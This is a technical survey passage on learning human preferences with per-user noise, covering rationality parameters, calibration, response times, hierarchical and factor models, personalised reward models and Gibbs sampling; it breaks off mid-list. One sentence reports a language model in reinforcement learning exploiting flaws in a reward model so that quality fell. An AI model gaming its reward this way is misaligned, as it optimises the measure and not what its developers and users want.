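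Combining several kinds of feedback causes a related problem. Setting one β to 1 is a convention, but setting a second one to 1 as well is a factual claim about how the two kinds of feedback compare. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) simulated a person who teaches a robot to navigate a grid in three ways: demonstrating a route, comparing two routes, or stopping the robot part-way. In one simulation, β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stops. A robot that assumed β = 1 throughout underestimated how reliable the comparisons were, so it misinterpreted the answers and chose less useful questions. The poor choice of questions was particularly harmful in this simulation.

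In principle, the data can show how noisy each kind of feedback is relative to the others, because all the feedback comes from one person with one set of utilities. Determining an absolute scale requires information that comparisons don't contain.

### Calibration on a known reward

A task in which the researcher already knows the utilities can provide this information. Ghosal and colleagues propose giving the person a reward function, for example by telling her how many points each colour of square is worth, and asking her to give feedback as if she wanted those points. The learner then has only β to estimate, and picks the value that makes her feedback most probable.

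In the simulations, the learner fitted β on four calibration rewards, with five pieces of feedback for each, and then inferred an unknown reward from five more. It did about as well as a learner that knew the true β, and when the feedback was very noisy, it did much better than one that assumed β = 1. Seven people also took part in a test, using controls that made demonstrations hard to give. Fitting β improved what the robot learned from their demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request.

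This method assumes that people choose as consistently when the researcher assigns points to the options as when they follow their own preferences. Suppose Alice picks the better option 88% of the time when it is worth 2 more points, so her calibrated β is 1. At home she picks 19 °C over 15 °C 95% of the time, and the system infers a gap of 2.9 points. If she takes more care over her own heating than over a game, and her β at home is 2, the real gap is half that. The system can't detect this error from the calibration answers alone.

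Even for one person in one task, β may change with the reward. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people with systematic biases and calculated the best-fitting β under many rewards. For short-sighted people, who neglected later rewards, it hardly changed. For people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes, it varied much more, and fitting β brought no improvement over assuming it was 1. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that giving someone an artificial goal may be difficult outside a laboratory, and leave open how best to estimate β without such a goal.

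### Payments

Money can replace the artificial goal because people already want it. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026) considers an electricity grid operator that pays households to change when they use electricity. Each household compares possible schedules, and the operator uses the answers to estimate the cost of the inconvenience each schedule would cause that household. The operator then chooses the plan with the lowest total cost and pays each household the amount by which its participation lowers the costs of the others. To add costs across households, the operator needs them all on one scale.

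The main analysis assumes that every β is known. An appendix shows how to estimate it. If schedule A pays Δp more than schedule B but costs the household Δc more in inconvenience, the household picks A with probability

P(A over B) = L(β(Δp − Δc)).

The operator first asks households to compare schedules with equal payments, which yields the product of β and the costs. It then offers the same schedule at two different payments, so that Δc = 0 and the answers depend only on βΔp. Since it knows Δp, it can estimate β and divide the product by it to recover the costs. Landolt and colleagues derive a bound on the error in the estimated costs that is proportional to 1/β, so the method works poorly for households that answer almost at random.

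Offering one schedule at two prices is mathematically convenient, but it probably measures the wrong kind of error. Almost anyone will choose $5 over $4 for doing the same thing, and anyone who picks $4 has most likely misread the offer. Choosing between a late laundry run and a cold evening is harder, and people may be much less consistent. If so, the estimated β would be too high and the estimated costs too low.

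Landolt and colleagues note that any pair of schedules could be used in principle, and pairs that differ avoid this problem. Suppose a household is equally likely to accept or refuse a late laundry run that pays it $3 extra. The inconvenience then costs the household $3 whatever β is, since L(0) is one half. If the household accepts 73% of the time at $4, its β is 1 per dollar. Either way, the costs are in dollars. This suits an operator that wants to minimise total cost in dollars, but a dollar may matter more to a poor household than to a rich one, and the payments do not measure that difference.

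### Two quality thresholds

A third approach asks people to judge options one at a time as well as in pairs. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to reward models for language models. It uses Thurstone's model with option-dependent noise, so each reply has its own mean utility r and standard deviation s. The standard deviation includes both disagreement between annotators and each annotator's own inconsistency, and the method does not separate the two.

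Their first proposition states that comparisons leave two things undetermined. Adding a constant to every r changes no probability, and neither does multiplying every r and every s by the same positive number. The second proposition states that two quality thresholds remove both ambiguities. Suppose annotators also say whether each reply is at least acceptable, meaning that its utility is above τ₁, and whether it is excellent, meaning that its utility is above a higher threshold τ₂. Let q₁ and q₂ be the proportions who say yes. Under the model,

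q₁ = Φ((r − τ₁) / s) and q₂ = Φ((r − τ₂) / s).

Writing z₁ and z₂ for the values at which Φ equals q₁ and q₂, these become two linear equations in two unknowns, with the solution

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

For example, set τ₁ = 0 and τ₂ = 1. If 84% of annotators call a reply acceptable and 50% call it excellent, then z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so r = 1 and s = 1. If 69% call another reply acceptable and 50% call it excellent, then z₁ = 0.5 and z₂ = 0, so r = 1 and s = 2. The replies are equally good on average and each would win half of their direct comparisons, but opinions of the second vary twice as much. The solution assumes that all annotators put the thresholds in the same place. If some have a stricter standard for "excellent", that difference will look like disagreement about the reply.

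Existing datasets rarely contain such labels, so Fang and colleagues generated them with another reward model or with language models acting as judges. They then trained reward models on four datasets in which annotators often disagreed. RewardBench tests whether a reward model gives the better of two replies a higher score. On this test, models trained on MultiPref, one of the four datasets, were right 72% of the time with the Bradley-Terry model and 73% with the Thurstone model without thresholds. With thresholds, accuracy was between 78% and 82%, depending on the source of the labels. Gains were less consistent on a second benchmark, where the Bradley-Terry model trained on MultiPref beat at least two of the three threshold versions.

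Fang and colleagues also used the reward models to improve a language model's output, and judged the results with a larger reward model. When they generated several replies and kept the one with the highest score, the threshold versions chose better replies than the other models. Scoring each reply by a low quantile of its estimated distribution, which penalises a large s, worked better still. In reinforcement learning, the language model soon learned to exploit the flaws of the Thurstone model without thresholds, and quality fell, but with thresholds quality stayed high throughout training.

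These results don't show that identification caused the improvement. Fixing the mean and spread of a single reference reply would also remove the two ambiguities in the first proposition, without any labels. The labels also provide direct evidence about the quality of many individual replies, and the competing models had no access to the labels.

### Response times

All three methods require extra questions, but response times can be recorded as people answer the existing ones. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) points out that even experiments designed for other purposes usually recorded them.

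The standard theory is the drift-diffusion model. While a user thinks, evidence for one option or the other accumulates. It drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the utility gap d, with random fluctuations on the way. She answers when the total reaches a for one option or −a for the other. A more cautious user has a higher a, so she waits for more evidence. The model implies that

P(A over B) = L(2ad) and mean time = (a/d)·tanh(ad),

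where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. If the researcher ignores the times, this is the β model with β = 2a. The times distinguish users whose choices look the same:

| User | Utility gap d | Caution a | Picks the better option | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong preference, hasty | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Weak preference, cautious | 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 3.05 |

We can recover both quantities by coding each choice as 1 for A and −1 for B. The mean choice is tanh(ad), and dividing it by the mean time gives d/a. The log-odds of the choices give 2ad. Multiplying d/a by 2ad gives 2d², so we can find the size of the gap without knowing a.

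*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses only the ratio d/a, because it aims to find one user's best option and dividing every utility by a doesn't change the ranking. Response times help it find that option faster. An online shopper skips nearly every product, so her choices barely distinguish products she mildly dislikes from those she would never buy, but she takes longer to skip the first kind. In simulations based on three real datasets, a system that used response times identified the best option more reliably with the same amount of user time.

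Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, calculated how much information response times add. With a = 1 and a gap of 1, where the user picks the better option 88% of the time, their formulas imply that an answer with its response time gives about as much information as 1.8 answers without one. At a gap of 3, where the user almost never errs, it gives about as much as 34. The mean time for each question is unknown, so they designed a loss function in which small errors in estimating it have almost no effect on the utilities. But they too learn only d/a when a is unknown, and they assume one reward function for all users. Adding up utilities across people would also require estimating each person's a.

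*ResponseRank* (2025) reviews earlier work and reports that response times can help predict which option people will prefer in new pairs if the noise is symmetric. Predicting how often people will choose that option requires the stricter assumption that the noise has the same distribution for every pair.

Response times separate caution from preference, but even the full drift-diffusion model can't separate preference from the quality of a person's attention. The formulas above assume that the random fluctuations in evidence have the same strength, c, for everyone. If c can vary, then ad becomes ad/c² inside both L and tanh, and doubling a, d and c together changes neither the choices nor the response times. A distracted user with strong preferences can therefore look identical to a focused user with weak ones.

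Response times also include time spent on things other than deciding, such as reading. Researchers often treat this part as constant, which is plausible when people compare two pictures. Sawarni and colleagues note that for text it may depend on what the user has to read. When annotators compare two long replies from a language model, a slow answer may mean that the choice was close or only that the replies were long.

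## Modelling each user with little data per user

Identifiability assumes unlimited data, but most people answer few questions. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, note that users in PRISM, a dataset of opinions on language models' replies, had an average of 5.7 conversations each.

So few answers can't support a separate model for each user, even if users never err. There are 100! ways to rank 100 kinds of sushi, and each answer can at best halve the number that remain, so a full ranking takes at least 525 answers. If a fifth of a user's answers are wrong, each carries at most 0.28 bits of information instead of 1, and the minimum rises to about 1,900. The learner can compensate for having so few answers only by assuming that users resemble one another. The models below differ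 in what they assume users have in common.

### Starting from the population

Suppose the system describes each option by a list of features x, such as a film's genre and length, and user i has a weight on each feature. A hierarchical model treats her weights wᵢ and her rationality parameter βᵢ as draws from a population:

wᵢ ~ N(μ, Σ) and log βᵢ ~ N(m, s²),

P(i picks A over B) = L(βᵢ · wᵢᵀ(x_A − x_B)).

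The mean μ is the vector of average weights. The covariance matrix Σ describes how much each weight varies between people and which weights vary together. The learner estimates μ, Σ and s together with the individual parameters from everyone's answers, often by Gibbs sampling. It has to set m to a constant, because only the product of βᵢ and wᵢ affects the answers. Even then, the distributions it assumes determine how it divides the variation between noise and taste, as Hess and Rose argued.

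*Agentic-Priors* (2026) describes the "cold start", when a user hasn't answered anything yet. Her posterior is then the prior, so the system treats her as an average person but is uncertain about her. Her first few answers can move several estimates at once, because the prior includes covariances between weights. Suppose the weights on action and adventure films each have standard deviation 1 across users, with a correlation of 0.6. If a user's answers show that her weight on action is 2 above average, the best guess for adventure is 1.2 above average, even though she has never compared two adventure films. *Fast Moment-Based Estimation for Hierarchical Models* (2015) fits a model of this kind to film ratings, counting four stars or more as favourable, and uses the covariances to find associations between tastes.

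As a shortcut, *The Bayesian Linear Information Filtering Problem* (2016) ran a separate regression for each past user in a test on Yelp reviews of local businesses, then gave new users a normal prior with the mean and covariance of those estimates. This exaggerates how much people differ, because the estimates vary through error as well as taste. If a weight has a true variance of 1 across users and each estimate has an error variance of 1, the estimates will have a variance of about 2. The prior is then too weak, so a new user's first answers will change the system's estimates too much. A full hierarchical model avoids this by estimating the two sources of variation separately.

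### The same answers, two different estimates

A hierarchical model pulls each user's estimate towards the population mean, an effect called shrinkage. The pull is stronger when the user's answers carry less information, so it depends on how noisy those answers are.

Two hypothetical users, Carla and Dan, come from a population in which d = u(19 °C) − u(17 °C) has mean −1 and standard deviation 1, so only 16% of people prefer 19 °C. On easy questions, such as 19 °C against 35 °C, Carla always gives the sensible answer, but Dan gets one in five wrong. The learner concludes that Carla never lapses and that Dan lapses on 40% of questions. Both then pick 19 °C over 17 °C every time the system asks.

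| Answers so far, all for 19 °C | Carla: estimate of d | Carla: chance she prefers 19 °C | Dan: estimate of d | Dan: chance he prefers 19 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 16% | −1.00 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.30 | 65% | −0.18 | 44% |
| 4 | 0.53 | 77% | 0.05 | 54% |

After three answers each in favour of 19 °C, the system would set Carla's heating to 19 °C and Dan's to 17 °C. This is reasonable, because most people prefer 17 °C and Dan could easily have given those answers even if he does too. If he does prefer 19 °C, he has to give the same answer more times than Carla before the system sets his heating to 19 °C.

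Knowing that a user is noisy makes the learner more cautious when it has only a few answers, but increases the strength of the preference it infers from many. Suppose Carla and Dan each pick 19 °C on 75% of very many evenings. The population mean then hardly matters, and Carla's gap is ln 3 = 1.10. Dan guesses on 40% of evenings, so he must pick 19 °C on 92% of the evenings when he pays attention, which implies a gap of 2.40.

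The example treats Dan's lapse rate as known. In practice the learner has only a few of his answers to easy questions, so it also shrinks its estimate of his lapse rate towards the population average.

### Factors that users share

A hierarchical model with weights on features needs someone to choose the features. A factor model learns them from the pattern of answers instead. It gives user i's utility for item a as

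uᵢ(a) = t(a) + Σ_c w_ic · v_c(a),

where t(a) is the item's general appeal, v_c(a) is its score on factor c, and w_ic measures how far user i shares the taste that the factor represents. Simpson and Gurevych (2020), in *Scalable Bayesian preference learning for crowds*, give the example of a factor that ranks science fiction novels, which matters a lot to some readers and not at all to others.

With 5,000 users and 100 items, a separate model for each user would require estimating 500,000 utilities in total. A model with ten factors reduces this to 51,100 numbers, only ten of which are specific to any one user. Everyone's answers help to estimate the factors, so a new user's answers only need to determine her ten weights.

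A user's weights can account for some differences in noise. If the model had no general term t, halving all of her weights would have the same effect as halving her β. But t applies in full to every user, so a model that gives a careless user small weights predicts that she shares the consensus, when in fact she answers at random. Fitting her answers would require personal tastes that exactly cancel the consensus. It is simpler to multiply the whole of uᵢ by a separate βᵢ.

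### Similar items and similar users

Factors estimated only from answers don't help with a new item that nobody has compared. A Gaussian process can predict its utility from its features. This is a prior over whole utility functions, under which the utilities of any set of items have a joint normal distribution, and similar items have similar utilities. A common choice for the covariance between items with features x and x′ is

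k(x, x′) = exp(−|x − x′|² / ψ).

For room temperatures with ψ = 4, the correlation is 0.78 between 19 °C and 20 °C and almost zero between 19 °C and 25 °C. An answer about 19 °C therefore also changes the estimate for 20 °C.

Khan, Ko and Seeger (2014), in *Scalable Collaborative Bayesian Preference Learning*, add a Gaussian process for each user to a factor model:

uᵢ(a) = μ(a) + wᵢᵀv(a) + sᵢ(x_a), with sᵢ ~ GP(0, σ_s²K).

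Here μ(a) is the item's general appeal, K contains the covariances between items, and sᵢ is the personal taste that the factors miss. The test used 200 Japanese customers and ten kinds of sushi, with three training comparisons per customer. The error measure is 1 for coin-flipping and 0 for perfect, confident predictions. The combined model scored 0.80, against 0.88 for Gaussian processes alone using the same approximation method. An error of 0.80 corresponds to giving the customer's actual choice a typical probability of 58%, so even with pooling, the model learned little from three answers per customer.

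The combined model's advantage over factors alone is less clear in that test. When both used a cruder approximation, the error was 0.854 for the combined model and 0.856 for factors alone. The item features helped more in a test with 5,000 customers, 100 kinds of sushi and ten comparisons per customer, where the best error was 0.69 for the combined model and 0.715 for factors alone.

Simpson and Gurevych use Gaussian processes for the factors, the consensus and the users' weights, so that users with similar backgrounds can have similar tastes. They fix the noise at a standard level and let the scale of the utility functions vary instead, which amounts to estimating β. They estimate one scale for the consensus and others for the factors, but none for individual users. Khan and colleagues also assume the same noise for everyone. Both models can learn that Dan has unusual tastes, but neither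 has a parameter for how careless he is.

### Types of user

Another assumption is that people fall into a small number of types, each with its own utilities u_c and noise parameters θ_c. If a share π_c of the population belongs to type c, then

P(user i's answers) = Σ_c π_c ∏ₖ P(yᵢₖ | u_c, θ_c).

A few answers can be enough to identify a user's type. Suppose 70% of users are of a type that picks action films over comedies 80% of the time, and the other 30% pick comedies 80% of the time. A user who picks the comedy in four out of five comparisons has only a 4% chance of belonging to the majority type. If both types followed their preference only 60% of the time, the chance would be 41%. Noise therefore makes it harder to learn a user's type, as well as what she likes.

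*Diverse personalized recommendations with uncertainty from implicit preference data* (2019) uses the Mallows model for each type. It assumes a central ranking ρ_c, and the probability that a member has ranking r falls with its distance from the centre:

P(r) ∝ exp(−α_c · distance(r, ρ_c)).

A large α_c means members stay close to the central ranking. A small one could mean that their tastes differ or that they report the same tastes carelessly, and α_c alone doesn't show which.

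The number of types is usually unknown, so one option is to fit the model with several different numbers of types and compare the results. *Bayesian nonparametric Mallows model for clustering preference data* (2026) does this for film ratings. It runs finite mixtures with 1 to 15 types for 300,000 iterations each, and compares them with a model that infers the number of types during fitting.

Sorting users into strict types also wastes information. Simpson and Gurevych point out that two people may like the same music in one genre and disagree about the others, and a model with separate clusters can't use that partial agreement. In *Towards autonomous decision-making*, Peters and Ketter (2013) give each user a personal utility function on top of one for her segment, and let her belong partly to several segments. Their model assumes one noise level for everyone. On comparisons they collected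 through Amazon's crowdsourcing platform, it predicted choices better than either separate individual models or a single model of the population.

*A Topic Modeling Approach to Ranking* (2014) instead treats each user as a blend of a few shared rankings and each answer as coming from one of them, so a user's contradictions may come from switching between rankings rather than from errors. A user who draws 80% of her answers from a ranking with A above B, and 20% from one with B above A, picks A 80% of the time. So does a user who follows only the first ranking but flips 20% of her answers at random. Pairs that both rankings put in the same order can distinguish the two users, because only the second user's answers to them ever flip.

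### When minority taste looks like noise

The greatest risk in estimating noise for each user is that the system will discount users' feedback because their preferences are unusual. This risk is highest in crowdsourcing models such as Crowd-BT. Simpson and Gurevych object that these models use one set of utilities for everyone and so treat every difference between users as an error.

Suppose Erin compares 40 pairs of films and never makes a mistake. She agrees with a clear majority on 20 pairs and, because she dislikes action films, disagrees with it on the other 20. Crowd-BT would estimate her η at about 0.5, the value for a spammer. Even with a Beta(10, 1) prior, which favours reliable users, the estimate would be only 0.59, equivalent to a lapse rate of 82%. If she disagreed on 30 pairs, the model could classify her as an adversary and count her answers in reverse.

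*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a method in which users compare replies from a stronger and a weaker language model. It infers how attentive each user is from how often she prefers the stronger model's reply, then trains only on labels from users it judges attentive. This removes people who click at random, but it could also remove someone who likes short replies if the weaker model writes shorter ones. The remaining data would then overstate how much people agree.

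Giving Erin her own utilities removes the assumption that causes the problem, but the learner then needs more evidence that she is reliable. Suppose no film appears in more than one of her 40 pairs, and the learner has no idea in advance which films she likes. Her first answer to each pair is then equally likely to go either way, whether she is careful or guessing, so the 40 answers give no information about her noise. The learner can estimate her noise by repeating questions, because someone who gives her true preference 90% of the time will answer a repeated question the same way 82% of the time, while someone who guesses will do so 50% of the time. Six matching repeats are about 19 times as likely from the careful user as from the guesser.

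Shared structure reduces the number of repeats the system needs. If the learner knows which films are action films, or has found a factor that separates them, Erin's 20 disagreements form a pattern that random clicking would hardly ever produce. Each disagreement then provides some of the evidence that repeating a question would. This protects users with minority tastes from being mistaken for careless ones if their tastes follow the factors, features or types in the model, but someone whose preferences follow none of them may still look careless.

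Mixture models can also show where a minority's preferences differ. *Modeling Preferences* (2023) applied one to a small panel that reviewed proposals, and identified an "outlier reviewer" without treating that person's scores as errors. The model then estimated the dominant group's preferences for use in the decision. The outlier still had no influence, but anyone running the panel could see that excluding them was a choice about whose preferences to follow.

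Modelling users separately has a cost even when it turns out to be unnecessary. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, derive a bound on the gap between a model's average loss on its training data and on the whole population. With m raters giving n answers each, and m large, the bound is approximately

√[ (2g/m) · (V_within/n + V_between) ], where g = ln(2/δ),

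and it holds with probability at least 1 − δ. V_within measures how much the loss varies among one rater's answers, and V_between how much the average loss varies between raters. A related bound covers the choice between models. If all users have the same preferences, allowing the model to distinguish between them cannot improve that bound and generally makes it worse, so the model may need more data to reach the same accuracy. If they disagree, a model that distinguishes between them can reach a lower error than any single model.

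For a fixed number of answers, the bound is lowest when every answer comes from a different rater, because further answers from the same person reduce only the V_within term. This is the most efficient way to learn about a population, but it makes estimating individual noise impossible, because one answer per person can't show whether anyone is consistent.

### A test on films and local businesses

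*Bayesian Preference Estimation with Inconsistent Feedback* compares a Bayesian mixture model that allows for inconsistent users with five methods that don't. One of the five is a plain Bayesian model that keeps a Beta distribution for each user and attribute, such as a film genre, and updates it with every like or dislike. Starting from a uniform prior, this model would give a user who has liked three comedies and disliked one an estimated 67% chance of liking the next.

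Each method recommended ten items per user. The table shows precision, the percentage of recommended items that the user liked in the test data. Collaborative filtering predicts a user's ratings from those of similar users and items.

| Dataset | Ratings per item | Plain Bayesian | Mixture | Collaborative filtering | Most popular items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | 306 | 1.24 | 1.68 | 3.28 | 1.45 |
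| MovieLens Small | 11 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Yelp | 32 | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

The mixture beat the plain Bayesian model by about a third on all three datasets. The evidence is strongest for MovieLens 1M, where the mixture got about 260 more hits among 60,400 recommendations. On Yelp, it got ten or eleven hits out of 66,510 while the plain model got eight, a difference that could easily be chance. On MovieLens Small, the mixture barely beat a list of the most popular films.

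Collaborative filtering had about twice the mixture's precision on MovieLens 1M but did badly on the other two datasets. The number of ratings per item probably explains much of this, since the method relies on finding people who rated the same things. Where many users had rated the same items, borrowing information from similar users helped more than allowing for inconsistency did. A factor model with a noise parameter for each user would do both. The scores measure only the quality of recommendations, so they don't show whether the mixture identified the inconsistent users correctly.

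### Personalised reward models

Developers of language models usually train one reward model on everyone's answers. Barreto and colleagues give the example of a question on which 51% of people prefer one reply and 49% the other. A system that always gives the more popular reply disappoints 49% of users, and one that alternates between the two replies disappoints everyone about half the time. Several recent methods personalise the reward by applying the factor model to replies.

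Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, call their version PReF. User i's reward for reply y to prompt x is

rᵢ(x, y) = Σⱼ λᵢⱼ · φⱼ(x, y),

where a neural network computes the shared scores φⱼ, and choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. For a new user, the system keeps the network fixed and estimates only the weights λᵢ. It chooses questions about which its current estimate is most uncertain, so 15 answers were as useful as more than 40 answers to random questions. *Active Preference-based Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (2024) also selects its questions, aiming for each answer to make roughly half of the remaining possibilities less likely.

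Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on 84 simulated users, played by language models with preferences such as long or short replies. The judges, also language models, preferred the personalised replies to the ordinary ones 77% of the time after five answers from a new user, 83% after ten and 85% after twenty. A separate reward model for each user needed about 25 times as much data to predict choices equally well. In a study with 28 volunteers who gave 15 answers each, the personalised replies beat those of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%).

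PReF has no separate noise parameter, but the length of a user's weight vector λᵢ partly captures how noisy their answers are. If two people have the same tastes and one has half the other's β, her estimated weight vector will be half as long, but the same reply will be best for both. The length of λᵢ can't represent lapses, which produce a fixed error rate even on easy questions. The volunteers may have lapsed sometimes, but the simulated users probably rarely did, so the simulations are a weak test of how well PReF handles careless people.

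The method also penalises long weight vectors, which is equivalent to a normal prior centred on zero. This shrinks a new user's weights towards zero, meaning no preferences, whereas a hierarchical model would shrink them towards the average user's weights. Barreto and colleagues also freeze the shared features and learn only a new user's coefficients, which they say takes only a few examples. They too use the Bradley-Terry curve for everyone, so their model can represent differences in noise between users only through the size of the coefficients.

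Lee and colleagues criticise earlier factor models for estimating each user in isolation and for ignoring uncertainty. In their variational reward factorization, a neural network turns each of a user's answers into a normal distribution with mean μₖ and variance σₖ², and combines them by weighting the more precise ones more heavily:

μ = Σₖ(μₖ/σₖ²) / Σₖ(1/σₖ²) and σ² = 1 / Σₖ(1/σₖ²).

The system compares a user's answers with several shared preference styles, such as concise or formal, and gives most weight to the closest. It needs only a small set of answers from a new user and no further training. On three benchmarks, including PRISM, it predicted choices more accurately than PReF and the other methods tested, for both familiar and new users.

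However, this uncertainty isn't an estimate of the user's noise. Two answers with a variance of 1 each have a combined variance of 0.5, whether their means are 1 and 1 or 1 and −1. Contradictory answers move the mean to the middle, but the estimate of the user's preferences is just as certain as if the answers had agreed. The weights on the styles also add up to one, so they can't all shrink for a careless user as they can in PReF.

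The training loss does allow for a different kind of uncertainty, which comes from a user's mixed tastes. If her weight is split between styles that give different reward differences for the same two replies, the model's prediction moves closer to 50%. For example, with equal weights on two styles whose reward differences are 3 and 1, the predicted probability is 84%, compared with 88% if both differences were 2. The adjustment depends on the spread of her tastes across the styles, so a consistent user would get the same adjustment as a careless one with the same tastes.

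A transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, could in principle infer a new user's reward directly from examples of her choices. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) prove in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that a simple one-layer version fails for some users even with unlimited answers. It averages the answers and multiplies the result by a fixed matrix, but the average isn't proportional to the user's weights. With one feature that differs by 1 in every comparison, the average is tanh(θ/2) for a user with weight θ. With a multiplier that is correct for θ = 1, the model would estimate a weight of 4 as 2.1 and predict that this user picks her preferred reply 89% of the time instead of 98%.

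Sun and colleagues attribute the failure to the answers themselves and show that adding response times fixes it. But their proof covers only this simple network. If the questions vary in every feature, each set of weights produces a different average, so ordinary logistic regression could recover the weights from the same answers without response times.

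## Gibbs sampling of noise and preferences together

A hierarchical model with ten weights and a lapse rate for each of a thousand users has 11,000 unknowns, plus those that describe the population. Gibbs sampling handles this many by redrawing one block of unknowns at a time while the others keep their current values. It draws each block from its conditional distribution, which is the posterior the block would have if all the other values were correct. One pass through the blocks is a sweep, and after enough sweeps the draws follow the joint posterior. The method is easy to run if a computer can draw directly from every conditional distribution.

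The sampler derived here fits the following model:

wᵢ ~ N(μ, Σ) and qᵢ ~ Beta(10, 2),

P(user i picks A on question k) = qᵢ·L(wᵢᵀxᵢₖ) + (1 − qᵢ)/2.

The vector xᵢₖ is the features of A minus the features of B, and wᵢ contains the user's weights on them. The lapse rate, 1 − qᵢ, and the Beta(10, 2) prior work as in the model of Aczel and colleagues. This model has no separate βᵢ, because scaling all of a user's weights has the same effect as changing it.

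### Why the logistic curve is awkward

A prior is conjugate if the posterior belongs to the same family of distributions as the prior. If a user labelled her own guesses, a Beta prior on qᵢ would give a Beta posterior, and updating it would only require counting. If she reported her utility gaps as numbers with normal errors, a normal prior on her weights would give a normal posterior. But she reports only which option she prefers, and the logistic likelihood of such answers has no convenient conjugate prior.

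Data augmentation solves the problem by adding hidden variables to the model. They must be chosen so that averaging over them gives back the original model exactly, and so that only standard distributions are left to draw from once they are fixed. For lapses, the obvious choice is one hidden variable per answer that records whether it was a guess. The logistic curve needs a second hidden variable, which statisticians took much longer to find.

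### The Pólya-Gamma identity

The solution came from Polson, Scott and Windle (2012), in *Bayesian inference for logistic models using Pólya-Gamma latent variables*. For any number a and any b > 0,

(e^ψ)^a / (1 + e^ψ)^b = 2^(−b) · e^(κψ) · ∫₀^∞ e^(−ωψ²/2) p(ω) dω, where κ = a − b/2

and p(ω) is the density of the Pólya-Gamma distribution PG(b, 0). A variable has the distribution PG(b, c) if it is the infinite sum

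ω = (1/2π²) · ∑ⱼ gⱼ / ((j − ½)² + c²/4π²), for j = 1, 2, 3, …,

where the gⱼ are independent draws from a Gamma distribution with shape b and scale 1.

For a single comparison, b = 1 and ψ is the utility gap wᵢᵀxᵢₖ. Setting a = 1 makes the left side L(ψ), the probability that an attentive user picks A. Setting a = 0 makes it L(−ψ), the probability that she picks B. So κ is ½ if she picked A and −½ if she picked B.

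The proof is short. Multiplying the top and bottom of L(ψ) = e^ψ/(1 + e^ψ) by e^(−ψ/2) gives

L(ψ) = e^(ψ/2) / (2·cosh(ψ/2)).

Polson and colleagues constructed PG(1, 0) so that the average of e^(−ωt) is 1/cosh(√(t/2)). With t = ψ²/2, that average is 1/cosh(ψ/2), and substituting it gives the identity for a = b = 1.

The identity helps because ψ now appears only in e^(κψ − ωψ²/2). For a fixed ω, completing the square shows that this is proportional to

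exp(−(ω/2)·(ψ − κ/ω)²),

which is a normal curve. The answer therefore acts like a direct measurement of the utility gap, with value κ/ω and variance 1/ω, so a normal prior on the weights gives a normal posterior.

Conversely, given the gap ψ, ω has the distribution PG(1, ψ), with mean tanh(ψ/2)/(2ψ), or ¼ when ψ = 0. With ω at its mean, picking A when the current gap is 0 acts like measuring a gap of 2 with variance 4. When the current gap is 4, it acts like measuring a gap of about 4 with variance about 8. Easy questions thus give less precise measurements, as they should. Although ω is defined as an infinite sum, Polson and colleagues also designed a method that samples it exactly and rejects at most about 9 in 10,000 proposals.

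### Hidden utilities and exponential races

For the normal link function, James Albert and Siddhartha Chib had published a simple sampler in 1993. Its hidden variable is the utility gap that the user perceives when she answers, as in Thurstone's model:

hᵢₖ ~ N(wᵢᵀxᵢₖ, 1), and she picks A if hᵢₖ > 0.

Given the hᵢₖ, estimating the weights is ordinary linear regression, so the weights' conditional distribution is normal. Given the weights, each hᵢₖ is a normal draw restricted to positive values if the user picked A and to negative values if the user picked B. Polson and colleagues note that attempts to extend this scheme to the logistic curve needed either an approximation or a second layer of hidden variables. Their own ω needs neither, but it doesn't correspond to anything the user perceives.

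Caron and Doucet (2010), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference for Generalized Bradley-Terry Models*, use a race. Let λ(A) = exp(u(A)), and suppose each option has a random finishing time, exponentially distributed with rate λ. The option that finishes first wins, and A beats B with probability λ(A)/(λ(A) + λ(B)), which is the Bradley-Terry model. The sampler keeps only the winning times and adds them up for each pair. If A and B met n times, the total T(A, B) comes from a Gamma distribution with shape n and rate λ(A) + λ(B). With a Gamma prior of shape a and rate b, the utilities then follow from

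λ(A) ~ Gamma(a + number of wins by A, b + ∑ T(A, ·)).

Leaving out the losers' times reduces the hidden information in the chain and makes it converge faster. In a related model for ranking more than two competitors, Caron and Doucet analysed the 2002 NASCAR season, where maximum likelihood has no finite estimate for four drivers who finished last in every race they entered. The Bayesian method can include these drivers in the analysis. It also gives a less extreme estimate for a driver who raced once and finished fourth. His maximum likelihood estimate was 2.74, far above those of the regular drivers, while his posterior mean was 0.11, with a standard deviation of 0.48.

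The Gamma priors treat the items as independent, which makes it awkward to encode the belief that similar items have similar utilities. *Comparative Judgement Modeling to Map Forced Marriage at Local Levels* (2022), which compares electoral wards, instead uses Pólya-Gamma variables so that the prior can include correlations. The sweep below also uses them, because feature weights with a covariance matrix need a prior that allows correlations.

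### One sweep

Let yᵢₖ be 1 if user i picked A on question k and 0 if she picked B, and let κᵢₖ = yᵢₖ − ½. Let Λ be the inverse of Σ and n the number of users. The sampler can start from any values, and each sweep has five steps.

1. For every answer, draw zᵢₖ, which is 1 if the user was paying attention and 0 if she guessed. The probability of 1 is qᵢpᵢₖ / (qᵢpᵢₖ + (1 − qᵢ)/2), where pᵢₖ is the probability that an attentive user with weights wᵢ would give this answer.
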